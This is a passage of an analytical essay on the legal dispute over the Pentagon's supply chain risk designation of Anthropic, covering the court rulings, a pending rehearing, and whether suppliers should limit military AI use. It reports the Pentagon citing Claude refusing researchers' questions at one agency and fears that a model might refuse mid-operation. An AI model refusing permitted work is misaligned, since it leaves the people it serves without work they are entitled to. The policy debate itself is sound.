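The courts also disagreed about the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the California court found the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the Washington court attributed the government's actions to the failed contract talks.

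The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its systems. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

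### Should a supplier limit a government's use of force?

The government bases its case on democracy and safety in battle. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Trump's June memorandum therefore says that no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though it allows exceptions of up to a year.

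The Pentagon told the Washington court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later fixed, and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms of use. A refusal to answer researchers is weak evidence of what would happen in battle, but the worry is reasonable for any model that can refuse.

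Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk would discourage companies from building safeguards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk.

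A company that refuses a use before signing a contract leaves the government free to buy from another supplier, but one that could switch off a model during a battle would hold a power over soldiers' lives that no voter gave it. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment, but the Washington court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Armed forces can reduce the risk of supplier interference by running a fixed copy on their own computers and approving each update.

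Anthropic's two limits also need different justifications. The limit on weapons depends on whether a model is reliable enough, a factual question that its maker probably knows more about than most buyers do. Independent tests could settle much of the disagreement, and this limit should lapse if models become good enough. Legislatures and courts should decide how far a government may watch its own citizens, and an AI company has no special expertise in that question. But Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models by April 2026, so a supplier's refusal was one of the few checks from outside the executive branch.

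Limits set by a supplier were a weak check, because the government needs only one company willing to work without them. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other companies, including Google and xAI, in its classified systems. If each of nine companies independently had an 80 per cent chance of insisting on a limit, the chance that all nine would insist would be 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent, so the government would usually find at least one that didn't. A company can also relax its own limits later without asking the public, whereas a legislature would have to vote.
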